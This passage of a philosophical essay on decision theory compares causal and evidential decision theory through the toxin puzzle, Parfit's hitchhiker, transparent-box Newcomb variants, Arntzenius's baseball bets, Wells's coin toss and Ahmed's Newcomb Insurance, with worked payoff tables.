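### Gauthier: a plan worth adopting is worth carrying out

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, holds that a rational person would drink the toxin. He starts from a case of David Hume's with the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later, and we would each do better by harvesting together than alone. You will help me only if you expect me to help you afterwards. But I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so once you have helped me, I gain nothing by helping you. You know this, so you don't help me, and we both harvest alone.

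A causalist will say that I did as well as a rational person could. Gauthier replies that being rational, unlike having weak muscles, does not limit what someone can do. A rational person chooses among possible acts for the best reasons, and helping you is possible for me. He concedes that my view of the later act can limit what I can do earlier. If I think helping you would be irrational, and I expect to be rational, I cannot sincerely assure you that I will help.

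His solution is to compare whole courses of action that I can choose. It would suit me best to give you a sincere assurance and then break it. I can do each, but I cannot choose them together, because an assurance I mean to break is not sincere. The best course I can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier also denies that I can weigh this consideration heavily now and discount it later. If I know I will discount it later, I cannot sincerely give the assurance now.

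This does not commit him to keeping every promise. His test is whether keeping an assurance leaves me better off than if I had never given one. Suppose I promise to meet you tomorrow come what may, forgetting that I need the time to prepare for an important interview. That promise fails the test, so he thinks I may break it. But if I offer you $100 for something worth more than that to me, I should pay the full $100, even if you would have sold it for $50.

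Both cases easily pass Gauthier's test. Someone who intends to drink the toxin and does so ends up $990,000 better off than if she had never formed the intention. The hitchhiker who pays loses $1,000, but she would have lost $1,000,000 if she had not intended to pay. If Gauthier is right, she can sincerely offer to pay and so get home.

Gauthier asks those who think drinking the toxin is mad to imagine that the billionaire would accept physical restraint as proof of intention. Just before midnight, someone ties you to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and at eight in the morning a timer releases the toxin. You would surely accept an uncomfortable night as well as a day's illness for a million dollars. Deciding to drink the toxin would then be better still, he argues, because you could sleep in your own bed.

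This example proves less than Gauthier wants. A causalist agrees that you should let yourself be tied up, and even that you should make up your mind to drink if you can. But the person on the couch, like the owner of the one-boxing device, has no decision to make when the time comes, so only the decision of the person who slept at home is in dispute. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, by Levy, likewise denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational. Gauthier's better argument is that the causalist's account leaves a rational agent trying to outwit her own rationality, and that we should prefer an account that does not. This has some force, but it assumes that we should judge a way of deliberating by what we gain from having it, including what it lets us promise. Someone who thinks that the reasons for an act must lie in the act and its effects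 will not accept this.

Parfit (2001) argues against an earlier version of Gauthier's view, on which it is rational to act on a disposition if you could reasonably expect it to be the best one to have. In his example, I make myself someone who ignores threats so that you can't use them to control me, and I have good reason to expect this to work. In a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. The earlier view implies that it is rational for me to refuse, even though I know we will both die. Gauthier later required that we have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition has made our lives go better, which excludes this case. The hitchhiker meets the stricter condition because she has reached town alive.

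The revision can leave me worse off, as Gauthier himself shows. Suppose that after you have helped me with my harvest, chance determines how returning the help will affect me. If I return it, I end up with 8 units of well-being with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Without your help I would have had 5. Giving the assurance and keeping it whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 to me, so I would like to give it. But in the unlucky case, keeping it would leave me with less than the 5 I would have had without your help, so by his test I should break it. I can therefore promise only to return the help if I am lucky. Given that promise, helping me is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to you, while not helping is worth 9. So you don't help, and I get 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

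So Gauthier's agents can also miss a course of action they would have chosen in advance. He reduces the problem by letting people adopt general policies, so that a promise that turned out badly can still be worth keeping if the policy as a whole has left them better off. He does not think any account can remove the problem entirely, because what you can reasonably expect changes over time, and no set of reasons will make your life go best as judged from every moment in it.

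### Bratman: looking back from the end of the plan

Michael Bratman also thinks that we sometimes have reason to stick to our plans, but he agrees with Kavka about the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), Bratman argues that we need plans that settle questions in advance, because we have too little time and attention to keep starting from scratch and cannot coordinate our activities unless we can predict what we will do. Plans therefore need some stability, but it is difficult to say how much.

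Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare place Bratman's answer between two others. One is sophisticated choice, which kept the woman away from the bar. The other is to keep following the ranking she had when she made her resolution, which the notes compare to a machine locked into its plan. (Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" gives earlier plans a similar authority.) Bratman also holds that it is rational to stick with a resolution only if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad you had stuck with it and would regret it if you had not.

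| | Would you regret following through? | Would you regret not following through? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering soda, as planned | No | Yes |
| Drinking the toxin | Yes | No |

The woman's craving will pass, and the next morning she will be glad that she ordered soda, but nobody who already has the million dollars will be glad to have drunk the toxin as well. Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, points out that if the billionaire paid people for drinking rather than for intending to drink, you could form the intention easily, since you would not regret having drunk. Unlike sophisticated choice, Bratman's account lets the woman go to the bar and order soda. It also explains why the same resolve would not win the billionaire's million dollars.

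Under Bratman's condition, whether the hitchhiker should pay depends on what she cares about. If she cares only about her own payoffs, she will regret paying the $1,000, since she was already safe when she paid it. She therefore cannot form a stable intention to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. If she would be ashamed of having cheated the person who saved her life, she would regret refusing, so she can promise sincerely. That is probably why paying the driver seems so much more sensible than drinking the toxin. But a CDT agent who minded the shame enough would pay too, so her concern for the driver saves her, and Bratman's condition only reflects that concern.

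Hinchman doubts that expected regret is quite the right test. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents, and you plan to spend a last loving week with them first. You expect to regret that week for the rest of your life, but you can clearly form the intention and keep it. Hinchman therefore replaces the regret you expect to feel with the regret you would imagine feeling, given the values behind your present intention, at having trusted that intention. The new test allows for the week with your parents but doesn't change the result for the toxin, because you could regret a pointless day of illness without any change in your values.

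In later work Bratman argues that sticking to a plan can matter in itself. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he suggests that people may care about governing their own lives over time, and that this concern can tip the balance towards keeping an earlier resolution when temptation comes. Someone who cared about this enough might find a reason to drink the toxin. But he also holds that a rational planner must suppose that carrying out the plan will be rationally permissible when the time comes, and Kavka thinks she cannot suppose this in the toxin puzzle.

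### The Newxin puzzle and success as a test

Gauthier argues against the standard view on the ground that an account of rationality should not predictably leave rational people worse off. In *The Newxin puzzle*, Andreou (2008) combines Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle to argue that people who revise the standard view to bring rationality closer to practical success must revise it much more radically than the debate had suggested.

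The following example, which is not Andreou's, combines the two problems to show how such an argument can work. Yesterday, without your knowledge, a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted whether you would drink a vial of toxin today if you found it on your desk and an extra $1,000,000 in your account. She deposited the million if she expected you to drink, and nothing otherwise. This morning you find the money, the vial, and a note explaining the arrangement.

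Because you have made no promise and formed no intention, under Gauthier's rule you should do what will make your life go best from now on, which is to leave the vial. With the illness priced at $10,000 as before, people who would leave it average $10,000, because the predictor pays only one in a hundred of them by mistake. People who would drink average $980,100. If the standard view is worse because Kavka's non-drinkers end up poor, Gauthier's view should be faulted here for the same reason. To do well, you would have to drink a toxin that you never planned or promised to drink, for money that is already yours. Gauthier could reply that a person might have adopted a general policy of behaving this way years ago, but that would not help anyone who hadn't.

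One response to this is to give up success as a test. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, instead pursues the test further. He proposes treating decision problems as thought experiments and asking what the experiment varies. If we vary the act and hold everything earlier fixed, the agent always gains $10,000 by leaving the vial and $1,000 by refusing to pay the driver. If we vary the agent's decision theory, the predictor and the driver respond to the difference, and agents whose theories recommend drinking and paying do far better. Both comparisons are causal, so someone who thinks that rational choice is about causes still has to decide which comparison measures rational choice.

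In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn argues that an agent can drink the toxin and take one box without abandoning CDT, if she adds to the usual description of her choice a model of how her beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. An ordinary causalist will ask why an agent who already has the million should still count what caused her to get it among her reasons for drinking.

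## Transparent boxes and baseball bets: the same trouble for evidential decision theory

In Parfit's desert, the EDT agent lost her lift because she would already know she was safe by the time she had to pay. Something similar happens to her in Allan Gibbard and William Harper's version of Newcomb's problem, where both boxes are transparent. The predictor works as before, but she sees what is in the boxes before she chooses.

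Your choice no longer tells you anything about the contents, and taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more, so EDT agrees with CDT that you should take both. The predictor will usually have foreseen this, so followers of either theory usually find the predictor's box empty. (The story has to exclude a few people. Meacham mentions someone who would take one box on finding it empty and both on finding it full, so that any prediction about him would come out false.)

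Before she looks, the EDT agent would like to be held to one box. Here is what each agent would give for a device that did this, if the predictor is right 99% of the time about people with and without one:

| When the offer comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Pays up to $979,000 | Pays up to $979,000 |
| After the prediction, before looking | Wants at least $1,000 to accept | Pays up to $979,000 |
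| After looking | Wants at least $1,000 to accept | Wants at least $1,000 to accept |

The EDT agent changes her mind when she looks, whereas the CDT agent does so when the predictor makes the forecast. Until she looks, the EDT agent's favourite plan is to look and then take one box whatever she sees. That plan is choosable for her but not implementable, just as one-boxing without a device was for the CDT agent on Monday.

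In Gibbard and Harper's case, the argument from riches also counts against evidentialists. Someone who takes only the predictor's box, whatever he sees in it, will usually become a millionaire, while followers of EDT get $1,000. In the dialogue that opens Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer named Erica explains that such a man is richer than she is because they faced different choices: he knew his box was full, and she knew hers was empty. A two-boxer can say much the same about Newcomb's original problem, where Erica had a million dollars in front of her and the two-boxer did not.

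### Paying not to look

The EDT agent does not need a device if she can avoid seeing into the box, because she will then take one box of her own accord. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) describes a variant, Viewcomb, in which looking is free but choosing without looking costs a fee. The CDT agent looks and takes both boxes. The EDT agent reasons that if she looks she will take both, which would be a sign that the box is empty. With a 90% predictor, she expects $900,000 before the fee if she takes one box without looking, and $101,000 if she looks and takes both. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. This conflicts with I. J. Good's well-known theorem that it is always rational to gather free evidence before deciding.

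Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* has a version with smaller sums. You must take one of two closed boxes, Less and More. The predictor is right 90% of the time, and More always holds $10 more than Less:

| | She foresaw Less | She foresaw More |
|---|---|---|
| You take Less | $100 | $0 |
| You take More | $110 | $10 |

V(Less) = 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $0 = $90

V(More) = 0.1 × $110 + 0.9 × $10 = $20

The chooser, who follows EDT, is playing for Oliver, an orphan who can see inside the boxes and begs her to take More. The show's producers offer to let him tell her what he sees, but she refuses, because if she knew the contents she would take More, which she now values at only $20. The producers then threaten to take $60 from Oliver unless she lets him speak. She still refuses, since $90 minus $60 leaves $30, which is more than $20. Gallow finds it hard to see this as rational, given that she cares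 only about Oliver's welfare and believes everything he would tell her.

The two formulas for expected value explain her behaviour. Let r be her probability that the predictor foresaw Less. If she learns what the boxes hold, she will value Less at either $100 or $0 and More at either $110 or $10. Her expected future values are $100 × r for Less and $100 × r + $10 for More, which are the values CDT's formula gives now. An EDT agent who is about to learn the relevant state can therefore foresee that she will rank her options as a causalist already does.

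In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) turns this into a general objection. His principle of Weak Desire Reflection says that if nothing will change between now and later except that you gain evidence, your present estimate of an act's desirability should equal the average of the estimates you expect to have later. EDT violates the principle because it uses probabilities conditional on the act, and these need not average out this way. CDT satisfies it if it describes the possible causal situations finely enough. To support the principle, Arntzenius imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and values, then learns more than you know, and can only advise you what to do. You should surely take his advice, and your better-informed future self is like that friend.

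An evidentialist can answer that people who follow such advice in Gallow's game average $20, while people who ignore it average $90. The causalist will say that the second group merely had fuller boxes. This repeats the old argument about Newcomb's problem, but the evidentialist must now also explain why she should pay to avoid learning something true and relevant.

### Ten bets on the Yankees

Arntzenius also looked for a case in which causalists would end up richer. In Meacham's version of it, the Yankees and the Red Sox play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each. You must bet on one team or the other every time:

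| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Without further information, a bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, a predictor who never errs tells you whether you will win it.

If she says that you will win, you will win $1 by betting on the Yankees or $2 by betting on the Red Sox, so EDT recommends the Red Sox. If she says that you will lose, you will lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox, so EDT recommends the Red Sox again. The EDT agent therefore bets on the weaker team in every game and can expect to lose $7 overall. On Arntzenius's account, the CDT agent ignores the announcements because neither they nor the bets affect the games. This agent always bets on the Yankees and can expect to win $7 overall.

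The EDT agent knows all this before the first announcement. At that point she too values ten bets on the Yankees at $7 and ten on the Red Sox at −$7, so she would pay up to $14 either to bind herself to betting as the CDT agent does or to have the predictor make no announcements.

The following figures, for a typical series in which the Yankees win nine games, show how sensible bets can add up to a loss:

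| Announcement | Always bets on the Yankees | Always bets on the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| "You will win" | 9 games at +$1 | 1 game at +$2 |
| "You will lose" | 1 game at −$2 | 9 games at −$1 |
| Total | +$7 | −$7 |

Within each row, the person who backs the Red Sox does better per game, but she does worse overall because she hears bad news nine times out of ten. Two-boxers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem for the same kind of reason.

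Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, object that the example averages over the wrong population of acts. They also argue that it is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when it makes sense to believe that an effect could precede its cause. Wells accepts that the argument against EDT fails. EDT recommends betting on the Red Sox only after an announcement, and people who have heard the same announcement do better by making that bet. The charge that EDT recommends a bet that foreseeably does worse depends on combining its recommendation after the announcement with the expected results before it.

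In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz thinks this defence assumes what it should prove. Ahmed compares people who had the same information when they chose, which favours EDT, whereas Schwarz would compare people for whom everything outside their control was the same, which favours CDT. He admits that he cannot justify his own method without begging the question, and concludes that all arguments from riches beg the question.

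The causalist's side of the example also has a gap, because the $7 depends on Arntzenius's assumption, made in a footnote, that the CDT agent has no opinion about which bet she will make. Wells shows what happens if she does. Suppose she hears that she will lose and is confident that she will back the Yankees. She must then expect the Red Sox to win, so by CDT she should back them instead. But if she becomes confident that she will back the Red Sox, she must expect the Yankees to win. Under CDT, backing the Yankees is better only if their chance of winning is above two thirds, and after the announcement that chance equals her probability of *not* backing them, so neither bet is ratifiable. A CDT agent who foresees this will pay a small fee before the series to silence the predictor, if she can, and so will an EDT agent. Both then back the Yankees and do equally well.

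In the baseball bets, EDT's ranking of two plans reverses when the agent hears something she could have paid not to hear, but the bets do not show that causalists get richer.

### Wells's coin toss and Ahmed's reply

Wells wanted a case without these defects. He thinks riches are evidence of good choices only when people have had equal opportunities. If an observer filled Newcomb's opaque box for everyone with blue eyes, blue-eyed people would get rich however foolishly they chose. So in his main example, a fair coin decides what is at stake.

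A box holds a cheque for $6,000 if the coin landed heads and a bill for $4,000 if it landed tails. You may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying looks absurd, since it costs $3,000 and changes nothing. But a predictor has forecast whether you will pay, and has set a light by this rule:

| | She foresaw you taking it free | She foresaw you paying |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Coin toss decides |
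| Bill in the box | Coin toss decides | Light off |

You may look at the light first. If you would rather choose without looking, you must pay a separate fee of $2,000.

Assume that the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and you pay for the box, she foresaw this, and the table leaves only one possibility, a cheque. If the light is on and you take the box free, the chance of a cheque is two thirds. The figures below are averages worked out in this way for each light, with how often each kind of person sees it:

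| | Light on | Light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the box free | $2,667 (75% of the time) | −$4,000 (25%) | $1,000 |
| Pays $3,000 for it | $3,000 (25%) | −$3,667 (75%) | −$2,000 |

The EDT agent pays $3,000 for the box whichever light she sees. Before looking, she values paying for the box at −$2,000 and taking it free at $1,000. She can trust herself to take it free only if she hasn't seen the light, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and averages −$1,000. The CDT agent doesn't pay to avoid looking. She takes the box free whatever the light shows and averages $1,000. Wells reports the same choices when the predictor is 99% accurate.

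The EDT agent cannot complain that the causalist had better boxes, because a fair coin determined what went into all of them. Wells argues that she cannot blame her inability to bind herself either, because the causalist also cannot bind herself and still does better. He concludes that EDT gives irrational advice.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Arif Ahmed denies that Wells has presented any decision problem in which causalists do better with the same opportunities. He argues that Wells's example yields four possible problems, and that in each of them followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT, though usually because they have better opportunities. He also offers his own case, in which causalists have equal opportunities and end up poorer.

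Taking each choice separately is one natural way to divide the case into four problems. Two of them concern what to do once you have seen whether the light is on or off. In the table, EDT's followers have a $333 advantage in each, because they are more likely to get a cheque. The other two concern whether to pay not to see the light, for someone who will pay for the box if she looks and for someone who won't. The theories agree that the first person should pay and the second should not. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, reports Ahmed's complaint along these lines, that Wells's two agents start with different evidence about what they will do later, so their opening moves are not comparable.

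Weatherson doubts that an evidentialist can consistently make this complaint. In Newcomb's original problem, the two-boxer expects an empty box and the one-boxer expects a full one, so they too choose with different beliefs about their situation. If that makes it unfair to compare their winnings, the argument from riches fails in the case evidentialists devised it for.

He adds a case in which the agents have the same beliefs at the point where they choose differently. You see how a fair coin has landed and say "Up" or "Down". A demon who has foreseen your strategy, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. If your strategy gives him no clue, he guesses at random.

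| Coin | You say | He guesses right | He guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

On heads, everyone says Up. On tails, EDT compares saying Up when the demon foresaw Up, which is worth 34 because he guesses at random, with saying Down when he foresaw Down, which is worth 44. It recommends Down. But your answer then always reveals the coin, so you get 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends Up on tails as well, so your answer doesn't reveal the coin and you average 127. Some other versions of CDT agree with EDT here, so the case does not favour CDT in general.

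Weatherson does not think that it refutes EDT either. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, EDT's followers would come out ahead, yet the size of the prize is irrelevant to anyone who has already seen tails. He concludes that we can compare riches to learn which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, but that evidentialists cannot coherently use the comparison to decide between theories of what to do now.

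Wells's argument that EDT is irrational because its followers are poorer therefore remains open to dispute. Anyone who rejects it on Ahmed's grounds should also be wary of the argument from riches against CDT. But separating the coin toss into four problems does not make the EDT agent's conduct consistent over time. At the start, she values looking and taking the box for free at $2,000 more than anything she can expect to carry out. Her aims never change, she updates correctly, and she knows that she will follow EDT throughout. Her verdicts in different problems still conflict, even if each is the best one in its own problem.

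### Gaining evidence and losing control

Oesterheld and Conitzer think an evidentialist would be a hypocrite to fault CDT for advising commitment before the prediction and two-boxing after it. The causalist can point out that she loses causal control over the contents in between. With transparent boxes, the evidentialist can similarly point out that she loses what they call evidential control when she sees the contents, because committing to one box is evidence that the box is full only until she sees inside.

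Each theory also has a version of the problem in which that event happens before the agent could have made any plans. For CDT, this is the earlier case in which the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born, so the agent never favours one-boxing. Meacham describes the counterpart for EDT, an agent who has always known what both boxes hold. She never expects one-boxing to make her rich, so she has no wish to bind herself to it. Both agents are likely to end up with $1,000, but neither goes back on an earlier plan.

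The EDT agent can keep her control over the box by shutting her eyes, but the CDT agent cannot keep hers by ignoring the predictor. On Monday the CDT agent wants to restrain a later self who will know nothing more about the contents but can no longer affect them. The EDT agent wants to restrain a later self who knows more than she does, only because that self will act on the knowledge. Ordinarily, the later self's greater knowledge would be a reason to let her decide.

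The EDT agent loses evidential control in the transparent boxes, but she gains it in the baseball bets and Wells's coin toss. Before the announcement, her bet is no evidence about who will win the game. Once she has heard "you will lose", she can infer the winner from her bet, because a losing bet on the Yankees means a Red Sox victory. Similarly, paying for Wells's box is evidence of a cheque only after she has seen the light. The announcement depends on both the bet and the game, and the light depends on both the forecast and the coin, so learning either one links two things that were unconnected. The control she gains leads her to a choice that she would have paid to prevent. An evidentialist can still say that new evidence makes a new problem, but she cannot say, as the causalist says of Newcomb's boxes, that the earlier plan made sense only while she had an influence that she has since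 lost.

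## Newcomb's problem followed by a bet on the predictor

In the transparent boxes and the baseball bets, an EDT agent drops her plan because of something she sees or hears after making it. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, presents a case in which a CDT agent goes wrong although nobody tells her anything between her two choices. He calls it Newcomb Insurance.

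You first face the usual two boxes, except that the transparent one is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. After you have taken your box or boxes, but before anyone looks inside the opaque one, you must bet on whether her prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins you $25 or loses you $75. Betting that it was wrong wins you $75 or loses you $25. You are almost certain that her prediction was right.

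Paul Weirich's (2015) review of the book gives the same amounts as Schwarz, who sets out the four possible courses in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*:

| Plan | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet inaccurate | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet accurate | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

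Since the transparent box is empty, taking it adds nothing. Without the bet, a CDT agent would be indifferent between one box and two, so any preference she has in this problem comes from the bet.

### Reasoning backwards from the bet

A sophisticated chooser starts with the last choice. Let q be your probability, once you have taken your boxes, that the forecast was accurate:

U(bet accurate) = $25 × q − $75 × (1 − q) = $100 × q − $75

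U(bet inaccurate) = $75 × (1 − q) − $25 × q = $75 − $100 × q

Betting that the predictor was accurate is better whenever q is above 75%. You are much more confident than that, so you will bet on accuracy whichever boxes you took.

You know this when you choose the boxes, which leaves only the two "bet accurate" plans. Let p be your probability that she foresaw one box:

U(one box) = $125 × p − $75 × (1 − p) = $200 × p − $75

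U(two boxes) = $25

CDT recommends one box if p is above one half and two boxes if it is below. If you expect to take one box, you will think the predictor foresaw it, so taking one box will look better. Likewise, taking two boxes will look better if you expect to take two. Both options are ratifiable, and CDT can lead you to either "one box, bet accurate" or "two boxes, bet accurate".

Each of these courses is causally dominated. In both columns, "two boxes, bet inaccurate" pays $50 more than "one box, bet accurate", and "one box, bet inaccurate" pays $50 more than "two boxes, bet accurate". The $50 comes from the terms of the bets. If you change both your boxes and your bet, you win the bet in the same cases as before, but a win pays $75 instead of $25 and a loss costs $25 instead of $75.

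An EDT agent also takes one box and bets that the prediction was accurate, which she expects to bring her nearly $125. She would have chosen this plan at the outset, so her preferences don't conflict over time. Her plan is dominated, as the causalist's is, but she already accepts a dominated act in Newcomb's original problem.

### Choosing the boxes and the bet together

Now suppose that you could settle both acts in a single decision. One would expect CDT to pick one of the undominated plans, each of which involves betting that the forecast was inaccurate. But none of the four plans still looks best once you suppose that you will follow it:

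| If you settle on | She probably foresaw | The best plan is then |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet accurate | One box | Two boxes, bet inaccurate ($175) |
| One box, bet inaccurate | One box | Two boxes, bet inaccurate ($175) |
| Two boxes, bet accurate | Two boxes | One box, bet inaccurate ($75) |
| Two boxes, bet inaccurate | Two boxes | One box, bet inaccurate ($75) |

Schwarz holds that an agent can rationally choose only what is ratifiable, so on his view you can't rationally choose any plan here. Deliberation can at most reach a stable state of indecision, in which no plan looks better than remaining undecided. Which state that is depends on whether the predictor can foresee your eventual act or only your indecision, and the story leaves this open. If she can foresee only your indecision, the stable state is an even balance between the two plans that involve betting that her prediction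 is inaccurate, and its expected value is $75. If she can also foresee your eventual act, you can be confident of winning a bet on her accuracy, and the stable state is an even balance between the two plans that involve making that bet. Its expected value is also $75, halfway between $125 and $25.

So the plans that a CDT agent can implement are not choosable, and dynamic consistency fails in that direction. The other direction, that every choosable plan is implementable, holds only because there are no choosable plans.

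Nothing that seems relevant changes between the two stages. You learn only which boxes you took, and you knew that as soon as you decided.

The two perspectives can agree if the predictor cannot foresee how indecision ends. You could then remain undecided about the boxes too, which would give you reason to bet that her forecast was inaccurate. That state is stable, is worth $75, and corresponds to the solution for whole plans. Schwarz thinks Brian Skyrms's account of how deliberation unfolds might support it, but he prefers a version of CDT that picks the best stable state, in which you take one box and expect $125.

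### "You could have done better"

Ahmed targets the two-boxer's complaint that one-boxing forgoes a sure $1,000. The complaint rests on the general principle that you should not choose an act if you know that it makes you worse off than some alternative you can identify. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences. The extended principle is that you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some other series you can identify would leave you better off.

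In Newcomb Insurance, CDT agents do this. A causalist who accepts both principles must therefore give up CDT. She can keep CDT by rejecting the principle about sequences, but Ahmed thinks this leaves the principle about single acts "completely unmotivated", along with the complaint against one-boxers.

Weirich and Schwarz both reply with the causalist's appeal to control. Weirich says that you have direct control over the options in front of you but indirect control over a sequence of later decisions, and would apply the principle only to those options. For Schwarz, the principle about single acts expresses the idea that you should make the most of your present situation, so a better result that you cannot now bring about is irrelevant.

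Suppose you are taking one box, confident that it is full and that you will later bet that the predictor was accurate. You would get $125. Changing only your choice of boxes would reduce this to $25, and changing only your bet would reduce it to $75. You would get the extra $50 only by changing both, but you never control both choices at once.

Schwarz's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma does not quite fit, because the two prisoners want different things, whereas you want the same total at both stages. Schwarz accepts in *More troublesome sequential choices* that people who care only about their common good cannot fall into a tragedy of the commons. A closer parallel would be two friends who want only to meet. Each expects the other to be at the worse of two cafés, so both go there, and neither could do better by going elsewhere alone. The appeal to control can therefore hold without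 any conflict of interest.

The friends would have no problem if one went first and the other could see where she had gone. Your later self knows what your earlier self did, but that does not help you. If you are again confident that the opaque box is full, you would like to take both boxes and then bet inaccurate for $175. But after taking both, you would infer that the predictor had foreseen it and that the box was empty, so you would bet accurate.

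Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, sees the central problem in how CDT treats evidence. When an agent is choosing an act, CDT ignores what the act indicates about things it does not cause, but once the act is done, CDT uses the same evidence in later decisions. One can therefore build sequences of choices in which a CDT agent is guaranteed to lose, and Ahmed concludes that CDT is wrong.

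A causalist can answer that she treats the evidence the same way throughout. Her choice of boxes is evidence about the forecast, but that is no reason to take one box, since the forecast is already made. When she bets, she is betting on the forecast itself, so she uses all her evidence about it. I think Ahmed is looking in the wrong place for an inconsistency in her reasoning.

Her conduct is still foreseeably dominated, and only the appeal to control excuses it. She must then allow the evidentialist the same excuse, because an EDT agent who pays not to look at Wells's light is also doing the best she can, by her own standard, with the one act she controls.

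If you had taken both boxes instead of one, you would still have bet that the forecast was accurate and ended up with $25. You might expect to feel regret once the bet is due, but Schwarz therefore calls it loose talk to say, "I took one box, so it is full. If only I had taken both, I could now bet against the predictor and make $175."

*A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz's post on a related case, raises a doubt that applies here too. If a two-boxer in the original problem is sure that the opaque box is empty and considers what would have happened had she taken only that box, she imagines knowingly taking an empty box, not being surprised to find it empty. Similarly, if you have settled on one box in Newcomb Insurance, you already believe that it is full. Had you taken both, you would have believed that the predictor had made a mistake, bet accordingly and won $175. One-boxing is then not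 ratifiable after all. Two-boxing isn't either, since by the same reasoning you would have got $75 instead of $25 by taking one box.

If that is right, backward reasoning never leads a CDT agent to either of the dominated courses. But an agent who updates on her evidence in the ordinary way would take her own two-boxing as a strong sign that the predictor foresaw it, whatever she had intended a moment earlier. Schwarz finds the first answer defensible but not obvious. He notes that this is a general weakness of backward reasoning, which assumes that an agent would go on believing and choosing as usual even after a step she would not rationally take.

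### Adding a coin

Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, gives you a third option at the first stage, which is to toss a fair coin and let it decide between one box and two. The predictor never errs about whether you will take one box, take two or toss, but she cannot foresee how the coin lands. This adds two plans, with payoffs averaged over the toss:

| Plan | She guessed one box | She guessed two boxes |
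|---|---|---|
| Toss, bet accurate | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss, bet inaccurate | $125 | $25 |

If you toss the coin, the predictor's guess is as likely to be one box as two, so tossing and betting that her guess is inaccurate is worth $75. No other plan is worth more when the two columns are equally likely, so this plan is ratifiable. The other five are not, which makes this the only choosable plan now.

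You can do better by choosing step by step. You can settle on taking one box, which the predictor will have foreseen, and then bet that the predictor was accurate, for a total of $125. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT recommends this because taking one box is the best of the stable choices at the first stage. This plan is therefore implementable but still not choosable, and you can no longer implement the only choosable plan.

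In earlier cases the agent would have paid for the power to bind herself. Here it would cost her $50. Schwarz explains why by separating what is in the box from what you make of it:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan (toss, bet inaccurate) | $125 | $25 |
| Best steps (one box, bet accurate) | $125 | −$75 |

Whatever the box holds, someone who can choose whole plans does at least as well as someone who chooses step by step. But the planner cannot rationally settle on one box, so she has to toss a coin, and her box is full only half of the time. The step-by-step chooser can settle on one box, and hers is certain to be full. The predictor gives her the kind of advantage that one-boxers have in the original problem. As in that problem, timing matters, because a CDT agent would pay up to $50 before the forecast to lose the power to choose a whole plan, but would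 have no reason to give it up afterwards.

With Ahmed's amounts, the conflict arises only if the predictor never errs. The two rows of the last table are equal when the box is full, so any chance that it is empty favours tossing. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of those who take one box. On the supposition that you will take one box, doing so and betting accurate is worth $123, while tossing and betting inaccurate is worth $124. Neither one-boxing nor two-boxing is then ratifiable, and CDT recommends the coin whether you choose a plan or decide step by step.

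If a successful bet on the predictor's accuracy pays $30 instead of $25, one-boxing with a 99% accurate predictor is worth $127.95, against $124 for tossing the coin, and is ratifiable again. Tossing the coin and betting that the predictor was inaccurate remains the only choosable plan. Being able to choose a whole plan can therefore be harmful even when the predictor is fallible.

### Which ratifiable option?

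These results depend on what CDT should recommend when several options are ratifiable. *Permissive CDT* allows any of them. *Best-equilibrium CDT* allows only the one with the highest expected utility on the supposition that you choose it. (An equilibrium is a ratifiable choice or a similarly stable state of indecision.) In the original Newcomb Insurance, permissive CDT allows both the course that brings $125 and the one that brings $25, while best-equilibrium CDT requires the $125 course.

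The difference is more serious in Psycho Insurance, another of Ahmed's cases. You may press a button, which costs you $1 if the predictor foresaw it and earns you $1 if she did not. Whether or not you press it, you may then bet on her forecast, winning $0.50 if it was right and losing $1.50 if it was wrong.

| Plan | She foresaw pressing | She foresaw not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
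| Press, don't bet | −$1 | +$1 |
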